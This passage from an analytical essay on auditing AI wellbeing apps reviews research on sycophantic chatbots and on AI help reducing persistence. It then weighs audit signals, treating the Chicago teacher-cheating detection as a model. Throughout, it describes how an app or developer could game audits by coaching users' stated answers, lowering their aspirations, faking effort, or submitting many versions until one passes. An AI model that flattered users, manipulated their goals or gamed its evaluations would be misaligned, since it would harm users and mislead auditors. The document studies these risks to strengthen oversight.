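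People who had read a flattering reply judged the same conduct more favorably, which resembles a shift in the reference point. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the study that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often. This may have led to the more favorable judgments by changing what people considered when they judged themselves.

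Vignettes would detect such a shift only if people had become more lenient toward everybody, not just themselves. Participants didn't rate anyone else's conduct, but researchers could test whether the leniency extends to others by adding a vignette about an invented person who behaved just as badly in a similar dispute.

Repairing a relationship takes effort, so willingness to do it is somewhat like willingness to strive. But people only stated their intentions, and the experiments don't show whether anyone later apologized. "Dependence" in the paper's title means only that, after a single session, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

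People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, according to the preprint. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

### Persistence after the help ends

An AI system can also reduce striving without changing anyone's goals. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which people solved problems with a chatbot's help and then suddenly lost it. In the first, 354 Americans worked on 15 fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5 on the first 12, and it would give them the answer if asked. Everyone did the last three alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

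On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the comparison was unfair because the researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and almost anyone could solve three with GPT-5's help. Exclusions removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group but 43 of 163 from the control group, so the control group probably kept a larger share of people who were good at fractions.

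Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone without AI beforehand. The differences became much smaller. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers gave up most, skipping 13% of the problems, compared with 5% among those who had asked for hints. These people had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways.

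A third experiment used reading comprehension, and Liu and colleagues conclude from all three that AI help reduces persistence. For fractions alone, the evidence for worse performance is stronger than the evidence for giving up. All the tasks were short exercises set by the researchers, and people may persist longer with goals of their own.

An auditor who measures striving by results could easily miss such an effect, because the people using the AI solved more problems and skipped fewer while it was available. Similarly, a coaching app that writes job applications could raise the number its users send from two a month to 50, while they spend less time looking for work. To detect this, the auditor would have to ask users how they spent their time or observe them for a while without the app. Less persistence may not always be a loss, since someone who can rely on the app next year may not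 need to write applications alone. But the auditor should not count the 50 applications as evidence of greater effort.

### Rewarding what happens later

If approval during a conversation is a poor guide to a person's interests, developers could measure later outcomes instead. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that every major chatbot provider should offer at least one opt-in mode trained on delayed outcomes such as less regret, greater clarity and steady progress toward goals. The paper reports no experiment but describes three kinds of training signal.

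The way to train a chatbot for wellbeing that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply on features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider someone else's perspective. It takes more resources to have a second model read part of a conversation and predict how things will turn out, then use its predictions as the reward. Following people for weeks or months and training the chatbot toward the conversations that led to less regret takes the most.

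All of these would probably be better than training on approval alone, but they would also create new targets. Progress toward a goal is an especially risky one, because it is usually a fraction:

progress = amount achieved / goal

The average client in the Philippine savings experiment had saved about 5% of her goal. A chatbot that persuaded clients to set goals one tenth as large would have raised that figure to about 50% without anyone saving more.

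Regret also depends on a reference point, because people regret a choice when they compare it with what might have been. Suppose a chatbot discourages a woman from applying for a job abroad. It can reduce her later regret by telling her how lonely people often are in such jobs. If it had never mentioned the job, she might have had nothing to regret. Signals that are easier to collect also have weaknesses. A chatbot can end every reply with "How might your sister see this?" whether or not it helps, and a model that predicts outcomes will make errors that training can exploit.

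Asking people later may not produce an informative answer either. Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks before asking people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the difference was the same whether the advice concerned a personal problem or a hobby.

Anderson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks along with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it would briefly explain why by referring to the user's goals or to evidence, and the user could overrule it. Developers would set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They would also publish what each mode optimizes for, repeat the same tests after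 every major update, and check whether some groups receive more encouragement or criticism than others. This last check could show, for example, whether a coach tells poor users to be content while encouraging rich users to aim higher.

The weak point is that users can change their goals. A coach should let people reconsider, but aspiration suppression works by getting people to lower their goals voluntarily. Measuring progress against the original goal would remove the incentive to do this, but it would also penalize good advice to aim lower. An auditor could at least record every change and check the transcript to see whether the user or the chatbot suggested it first.

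Critics may also object that long follow-ups produce noisy data and intrude on privacy. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, and they want participation to be voluntary and as little data as possible to be collected. They point out that developers already optimize for engagement, which can affect people's lives for years without anyone measuring the result.

### Capping how far preferences may move

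A different approach is to limit how much a system may change people at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat people's preferences as something that develops through interaction with AI, and propose limits on this development. Their main limit compares a person's expected preferences at time t under the system with those under some baseline:

Δ(t) = distance between (expected preferences with the system) and (expected preferences with the baseline)

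The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a total budget B, and Δ(t) must never exceed a maximum δ. The baseline could be very little AI involvement or, for an educational app, a human tutor.

In an audit of aspirations, such a cap, unlike an aspiration index, doesn't reward a developer for raising stated aspirations. It limits changes in both directions, so it discourages developers from inflating aspirations as well as suppressing them.

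But a system rewarded for satisfaction can still increase its reward by using up the allowance. Suppose the budget is 60 and the maximum is 5, with aspirations on the same 0 to 100 scale as in the earlier invented example. An app immediately lowers a man's aspiration by 5 points and keeps it there for 12 months. The monthly differences add up to 60, so the app stays within both limits, and his satisfaction rises by 0.25 points. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits only the size of the difference at any moment, so the app could lower his aspiration by the full 5 points in its first conversation. Capping the change in Δ from one month to the next would fix this.

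A larger problem is that nobody can observe preferences directly. Kanwal and Tran expect systems to infer them from behavior, feedback and language. If a man has learned to say 60 while hoping for 44, a cap based on his answers registers no change.

An auditor who compared users' average aspirations with a control group's would also miss changes that cancel out. An app that raised half of its users' aspirations by 10 points and lowered the other half's by 10 points wouldn't change the average.

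Kanwal and Tran add four further conditions. The table gives, for each, a way that aspiration suppression might still satisfy it.

| Condition | What it requires | How suppression might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, the person doesn't reject how things went | Someone who has given up an ambition may be glad of it |
| Inner coherence | Immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't stay in conflict | Giving up a demanding goal ends the conflict |
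| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow | True stories can make contentment more appealing |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what the person wants, the system keeps their options open | The options remain, but the person no longer wants them |

Requiring inner coherence could even encourage a system to suppress people's aspirations. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support a family but whose long hours undermine family life, and suggest that this person may need to revise the income goal. This can be good advice, but a system that has to keep such conflicts low would have a reason to give it to almost anyone with a demanding ambition.

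Epistemic integrity looks more useful because an auditor can check some of the relevant beliefs against facts. If an app's users come to underestimate what other families in their town earn, or how many people complete a training course, the auditor can find out by comparing their answers with official figures. Coached users could give the right figures without believing them, but they would at least have seen them.

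Kanwal and Tran leave the measure of distance, the baseline and all the limits for others to choose, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments. They also say that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences result from discrimination or addiction. Low aspirations can have similar causes, and a strict cap on preference change might have ruled out the workshop that raised poor Kenyan women's aspirations.

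## Which combinations of signals are hard to manipulate together

Every audit signal has a weakness that an app could exploit, but the weaknesses differ. Coaching that raises stated aspirations doesn't change a bank balance, and a feed that makes Ana's life look harder doesn't change how dark a circle looks. So an auditor could use several signals and credit a gain in wellbeing only if all of them look right. Signals are jointly hard to manipulate if the only practical way to make them all look right is to improve people's lives.

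To be hard to manipulate together, the signals should be chosen so that no single easy action can fake them all. Their errors should also have different causes, so that an app that passes one check by luck is no more likely to pass the next. Some signals should be outside the app's influence, such as a goal the user wrote down before installing it.

### Independent errors and shared causes

Suppose a harmful app can fake each of three signals 30% of the time. If its successes are independent, it fakes all three in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. If every success has the same cause, the app fakes all three in 30% of cases, and checking the second and third signals gives no extra protection.

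A small shared cause is enough to spoil most of the benefit. Suppose that in 10% of cases, coaching fakes all three signals at once. In the remaining cases the successes are independent, at a rate of 22.2% each, so that each signal still fails 30% of the time overall. The app then passes all three checks in

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ = 11%

of cases, about four times as often as with fully independent errors. Three more signals of the same kind would lower this only to 10%, because they do nothing about the coaching. An auditor in this position should look for one signal that coaching can't affect.

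Shared causes also become more common once developers select versions of an app that do well on the audit. Among ordinary apps, inflated satisfaction and inflated aspirations may be only weakly correlated. But a developer who keeps only the versions that do well on both measures will tend to keep those in which one chatbot habit raises both. An auditor who estimated the correlation before this selection would then be too optimistic about how hard the two measures are to manipulate together.

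Requiring every signal to look right also makes a good app more likely to fail. If a good app fails each check 10% of the time by bad luck, it passes three independent checks 73% of the time and six only 53%. The auditor can reduce such failures with larger samples, or treat a single bad result as a reason to investigate.

### Two signals in Chicago classrooms

Some of the best evidence that joint signals can expose gaming comes from schools. Chicago's school district used a multiple-choice test to decide which schools to put on probation and which children had to attend summer school. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the answers from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had cheated, for instance by changing children's answer sheets.

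Their first signal was a large gain in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a loss the next year, since children don't keep knowledge they never had. They computed

score = g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

where g₁ is the class's rank among all classes for this year's gain, from 0 to 1, and g₂ is the rank of the same children's gain the following year. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 1.71. A class with a good teacher might rank at 0.95 and then at 0.60, which gives 1.06.

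The second signal was a suspicious pattern of answers. It combined four measures, including whether many children gave identical blocks of answers and whether classes got the hard questions right but the easy ones wrong.

In most classrooms, suspicious answers and unusual score changes were only weakly related. Among classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, the share with unusual score changes rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in the middle of the distribution to estimate how large that share would be without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. An auditor of wellbeing apps could similarly check whether sudden jumps in satisfaction are much more common in, for example, apps whose users describe their goals in nearly identical words. The auditor could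 use apps with ordinary wording to estimate how often such jumps happen anyway.

The school district then invited the two economists to help choose classrooms for a retest in 2002, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002). Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets. The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so the first signal could include only the current year's gain. The table shows average results for reading, except in the last row, which combines reading and mathematics. A typical child gains about 15 points a year.

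| Group | Classrooms | Gain before the retest | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains only | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Classrooms with both large gains and suspicious answers lost more than a year's progress, while those with large gains and normal answers lost none. An auditor who looked only at gains would have suspected both groups, but one who required both signs would have cleared the 21 classrooms with suspicious answers and ordinary gains, which also lost a lot. Jacob and Levitt think the teachers in these 21 classrooms had taught badly and cheated to hide it.

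The retest also showed that getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a large loss. Identical blocks of answers predicted much less, though they look the most damning. Classrooms in the most extreme 1% on three of the four measures lost about 11 points more than unsuspicious classrooms, and those that extreme on all four lost about 21 points more. An auditor of wellbeing apps would probably also misjudge some signals and would need something like the retest to find out which.

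The retest led to investigations of 29 classrooms. According to the *Chicago Maroon*, a student newspaper, six teachers were fired and three principals were reprimanded.

The method is much weaker against moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested their algorithm by altering answer sheets themselves. When they changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught only 4% of cases. When they changed six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60%. The Chicago teachers also had little chance to adapt to the new method. A developer who could test versions of an app against a known algorithm would probably learn to stay just below its threshold.

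### Averages and random draws

The auditor could average the signals instead of requiring every one to look right. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest this as a research direction, reasoning that gaming all the evaluators at once is harder than gaming one, which may be easy. If the signals' errors are independent and about equally large, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of signals, so averaging four signals halves it.

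Thick tails limit this benefit, because the average has a tail as thick as its worst signal's. Suppose an app deserves a 5, and three signals give it 5, 6 and 94, the last because a few users claimed to hope for absurd incomes. The average is 35, but the median is only 6, because one extreme signal has little effect on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that robust statistics offers better tools than a plain average. But if coaching fakes two of the three signals, the median will be wrong too.

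They also conjecture that an auditor could choose a measure at random, which may work about as well as averaging and costs less when each measure is expensive. However, random choice leaves the same incentive as averaging. If coaching adds 6 points to one of three signals and nothing to the others, it raises both the average and the expected score under random choice by 2 points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether random choice can withstand thick tails, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave combining several measures to future work.

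A random draw does more when the app has to pass every signal drawn. Suppose the auditor has six signals, the app can fake three of them, and the auditor draws three. The chance that all three are ones the app can fake is

3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/20

Checking three signals instead of all six halves the auditor's work, but if the app can fake three of the six, there is a 5% risk that it can fake every signal the auditor draws. That risk rises to 20% if the app can fake four signals and to 50% if it can fake five. The auditor must also draw the signals only after the developer has settled on a final version, because otherwise the developer can prepare for those three.

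This calculation assumes that any signal the app can't fake would expose it, which is often untrue. Circles are hard to fake, but they look the same to someone who has given up on a career. A useful signal has to respond to the harm as well as resist manipulation.

### What each signal would expose

The table rates seven signals against five manipulations. "Yes" means the signal would normally give the auditor a reason to investigate, and "partly" means it would do so only under certain conditions. The entries are judgments based on the experiments and arguments in earlier sections. Nobody has tested them all against a system that was trying to pass the audit.

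| Signal | Coached aspirations | Lowered standards | Reinterpreted vignettes | Taught scale use | Token effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aspirations | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Vignettes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Visual calibration | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Records of striving | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Choices with real stakes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
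| Goals recorded before exposure | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Randomized unexposed group | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

**Coached aspirations.** A user hopes for an income of 44 but has learned to say 60. Stated aspirations repeat the coached answer, and vignettes and circles don't detect the coaching because they measure how people rate things. Records of striving can expose it, as the lender's accounts did in the Philippines when clients named higher savings goals without saving more. A choice with real stakes, such as 20 in cash or 40 toward a training course, can also expose it. Someone who has only learned what to say will probably take the cash, although people sometimes spend real money to please a researcher. A goal recorded before the coaching helps if the user said 44 then, but not if the user already said 60 and the coaching kept that answer in place. A comparison with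 an unexposed group shows that the app's users state higher goals than other people, which would look like success.

**Lowered standards.** In this case, the app talks people out of their hopes but doesn't coach their answers. Their stated aspirations fall, but the auditor can see this only by comparing them with an earlier record or an unexposed group, so those two signals get a "yes". Vignettes reveal the change only if people apply the lower standard to others too, and circles don't reveal it. People strive less and become less willing to pay for their old goal, but both can also happen when someone has nearly reached the goal.

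**Reinterpreted vignettes.** A news feed has made Ana's life in the vignette look harder to users. Users' vignette ratings alone can't show this distortion, and neither can the five other signals that don't involve vignettes. The unexposed group rates the same vignettes, so the auditor would notice if users gave Ana a 4 and that group gave her a 6. But the difference could have a harmless cause if the users' own lives have improved. An auditor who doesn't use vignettes can ignore this manipulation.

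The **taught scale use** column is the only one without a "yes". Aspirations, recorded goals, striving and real choices involve money, time or concrete plans, so they don't depend on how people use a rating scale. Vignettes and circles expose an app that teaches its users to give higher numbers for everything, especially if an unexposed group answers the same questions. None of these signals exposes an app that inflates only people's ratings of their own lives, so the auditor would also have to ask people whether they feel more satisfied than last month.

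An app can create the appearance of effort by sending fifty job applications for a user who spends no more time looking for work. Records count the applications, so the app looks effective when its users are compared with people who don't use it. Stated aspirations, vignettes and circles show nothing unusual. A real choice exposes the lack of effort if it requires something the app can't supply, such as the user's time on Saturdays. A specific recorded goal also helps. If the user wrote that she wanted to qualify as a nurse, fifty applications for unrelated jobs don't count as progress.

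### Three combinations

The easiest combination to collect is an interview that asks about satisfaction and aspirations and has people rate a few vignettes and circles. It takes minutes and requires no access to anyone's records. But most of the answers depend on what users have learned to say or how they have learned to see their own lives, so the errors share a cause. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that he in particular should hope for less, and coaches him to keep stating his old aspiration. His satisfaction rises, his aspiration looks unchanged, and his ratings of the vignettes and circles stay the same, so none of the checks reveals the manipulation. This combination is therefore useful for little more than finding careless developers.

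A second combination uses goals recorded before people were exposed to the app, records of their striving and outcomes, and a choice with real stakes. To fake all three, the app would have to get people to keep spending their own time and money on their original goals. That is close to making them strive, so faking these signals would take nearly as much effort as producing real striving.

This combination is also expensive, since offering 40 toward a course to 500 users and 500 other people could cost 40,000 in offers alone. Many important goals leave no record. People with no money to spare may take the cash even if they badly want the course, so the auditor should compare them only with people in similar circumstances. The combination also measures little of how people feel, so the auditor can't use it to confirm that a reported gain in satisfaction is real. An app could pass by pushing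 people to persist with hopeless goals.

In the third combination, the auditor adds a randomized unexposed group and asks both groups about their aspirations, the vignettes and the circles. This combination is the hardest to carry out, because the developer has to withhold the app from some people and the auditor has to interview them. But it lets the auditor learn which changes the app caused. Of the three combinations, only this one has a good chance of exposing a feed that changes how people see the vignettes.

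The main weakness of comparing exposed people with unexposed people is that the AI may affect the unexposed group indirectly. Suppose a feed lowers its users' average aspiration from 60 to 52. Their neighbors don't use it, but they talk to people who do, and their average falls from 60 to 57. A trial that compares users with their neighbors finds a drop of 5 points instead of 8.

Spillovers can also make an app look better than it is. If users become 0.2 points more satisfied and talk about their success, their neighbors in the control group may become 0.1 points less satisfied by comparison. The measured gain would then be 0.3 points, a third of which comes from harm to the neighbors.

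The auditor can measure such spillovers by randomizing towns first and then people within them. This produces three groups: users, nonusers in the same towns, and people in towns without the app. In the feed example, their average aspirations would be 52, 57 and 60. The spillover is the difference between the last two groups, and the full effect is the difference between the first and the last.

Randomizing whole towns takes a much larger sample, because people in one town resemble each other. With m people per town and a correlation r between the answers of people in the same town, the auditor needs

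1 + (m − 1) × r

times as many people as in a trial that randomizes individuals. For 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.05, that is 3.45 times as many. The Kenyan study of aspirations worked in 415 villages, which gives an idea of the scale. Even this design fails for a national news feed, since no town would be free of its influence. The auditor would have to act before the feed spreads, for example by having the developer introduce it in randomly chosen towns first.

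### Keeping a signal held out

A signal doesn't stay held out just because its questions are secret, since the audit results also carry information about them.

Suppose a developer has forty harmful versions of an app, each with a 2.7% chance of passing three independent checks. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.973⁴⁰ = 67%

If the developer may submit all forty versions and release whichever passes, an audit that looked very strict will probably let a harmful one through. This can happen even if the developer never sees the questions and learns only whether each version passed.

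The problem is similar when the auditor reports scores. If forty versions are equally good and each audit score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will on average be about 2.2 points too high. The auditor can correct for this luck by auditing the winning version again with new respondents. But if that version won because its weekly check-in happens to give respondents practice with the auditor's questions, it will do well again, so the second audit needs different questions as well as different people.

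Reusing questions also exposes them. Jacob and Levitt note that Chicago used the same three test forms for regular testing, retests and summer school, so teachers had probably seen the same exam several times over the years. The guarded retest worked because nobody could change the answer sheets, but it would have been less reliable at catching teachers who had taught the questions in advance.

Limiting submissions is a simple protection. With one submission a year, a harmful version has a 2.7% chance of passing. If the developer submits four harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. The auditor can also avoid giving detailed scores, replace some signals every year, and keep one signal in reserve for versions already in use. These measures only slow down what developers learn about the held-out signals, because whenever the auditor acts on one, developers learn something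 about which apps do well on it.

Selection can favor apps that pass a test even when no developer is trying to pass it. Suppose a regulator withdraws every app that fails a secret test, and new companies imitate the apps that remain. After several rounds, the apps on the market will be adapted to the test, although nobody outside the regulator's office knows what it measures. This process is slow, but auditors should expect any signal with consequences to become less informative over time.

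### When giving up is healthy

A person who stops pursuing a goal and feels better may have had good advice. *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003) argues that people benefit from being able to withdraw effort and commitment from goals they can't reach. Letting go spares them further failure and frees time for other things. One earlier study it cites found higher wellbeing among women who had let go of the wish for children of their own after having them became biologically impossible.

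In the first of their own studies, 115 American students reported how easily they gave up unattainable goals and how readily they took up new ones. Those who gave up unattainable goals more easily reported less stress, fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems and more control over their lives. Those who took up new goals more readily reported the same, along with a stronger sense of purpose. The study measured everything with one questionnaire, so it can't show that giving up goals caused the benefits.

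An auditor would have serious difficulty telling healthy disengagement from aspiration suppression, because both involve a lower aspiration, less striving and possibly more satisfaction. Someone can also give up the wrong goal for good reasons, because people often can't tell whether a goal is within reach. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on disengagement, notes this uncertainty and concludes that more thought is needed about when giving up is the better choice.

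New goals may be the most useful clue. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) combined 235 studies in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment*. The table gives the average correlations.

| | With wellbeing | With distress | With progress toward goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Taking up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 |

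People who gave up goals had somewhat less distress but no more wellbeing, and they made less progress. (The correlations of 0.10 and −0.03 could be due to chance.) People who took up new goals reported clearly higher wellbeing. So if an app's users give up their goals, take up no new ones and still report much higher life satisfaction, the result is unusual enough to investigate.

This is only a rough guide. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality because many of the studies measured everything at a single point in time, results varied widely, and studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published. By contrast, *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013), a study of people with one specific blocked goal, found that those who had disengaged more at the start became more depressed over time, although taking up new goals was also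 associated with higher life satisfaction in this study.

Suppose two men who each spent 10 hours a week studying medicine give it up. One starts a nursing course and studies for 8 hours a week. The other does nothing new and says he is content. Both dropped the same goal and feel better, but the first man's total striving fell by only 2 hours a week, so the auditor should measure total striving as well as striving toward the original goal. A developer could then make the app suggest trivial new goals, such as drinking more water, so the auditor would also have to check whether people put real time or money into them. Even so, the second man may have made the right choice if he was exhausted and wanted to spend his evenings with his children.

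Comparing groups avoids having to judge each person's decision to give up a goal. Before anyone uses the app, independent advisers could rate each person's goal as realistic or unrealistic. A good coach should talk people out of unrealistic goals much more often than realistic ones. If the app makes an extra 20% of users in each category give up, compared with the unexposed group, it is apparently discouraging people regardless of their chances. If it makes an extra 30% give up unrealistic goals and an extra 2% give up realistic ones, it looks more like a good coach. The comparison depends on the advisers' judgment, and they could easily underestimate what poor people can achieve. But the developer can't influence ratings made before anyone installs the app.

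### Privacy and secrecy

The signals hardest to fake are often the most intrusive. Bank balances, school attendance and job applications reveal a lot about a person, and poor people may have more to lose if this information reaches a landlord or a benefits office.

The auditor can avoid seeing most of the personal data. To find out whether an app's users save more than other people, a bank could calculate the average savings of 500 users and 500 nonusers and send the auditor only those two numbers. The bank would still need to know which customers used the app, and averages for small groups could reveal individuals' savings.

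People should also be free to refuse, and refusals bias the results. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users agree to share their records, and they study 5 hours a week while the others study 1 hour. The auditor would see an average of 5 hours, but the true average is 2.6. An app could increase this bias by encouraging its least active users to refuse. If people are asked for consent before being randomly assigned the app, the app can't affect who agrees, but the results still describe only the kind of people who agree. Jacob and Levitt report that some principals and parents in Chicago refused the retest, and that the district limited the number of retests per school because heavily targeted schools objected.

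Choices with real stakes work best when people don't know that an auditor is watching, but secretly testing people who may be short of money is hard to defend. A reasonable compromise would be to tell participants at the start that some of the offers they receive during the year will be part of a study, without saying which. They could then decline, and they would keep any money they chose.

If an auditor can block a product based on a secret test, the developer can't find mistakes in the test, and the public can't tell whether the auditor is competent or fair. Publishing every question in advance would solve this but make coaching easy.

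The auditor could publish the full list of possible signals and the rules for passing without making the audit much easier to game, as long as it kept the draw secret until the audit was over. Depositing a sealed copy of the draw with a court beforehand would prove that the auditor didn't choose the signals to get a particular result. Researchers could examine old questions once the auditor stops using them.

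The Chicago district also needed more than the algorithm's results before it punished teachers. Suspicious patterns led to a retest under controlled conditions, and the worst retest results led to an investigation that included school visits and a search for erased answers. An auditor could likewise treat secret signals as a reason to run a second test whose method and results the developer can see and dispute. This gives a developer who has done nothing wrong a chance to show it, but the second test has to come soon enough to protect the app's users. Second tests also use up resources. Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating happened in about 200 Chicago classrooms each year, but the budget allowed at most 120 retests, and 41 of the 117 carried out went to classrooms that nobody suspected. Without those 41, the district couldn't have told whether the suspected classrooms lost points because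 of cheating or because children try less hard on a test that doesn't count.
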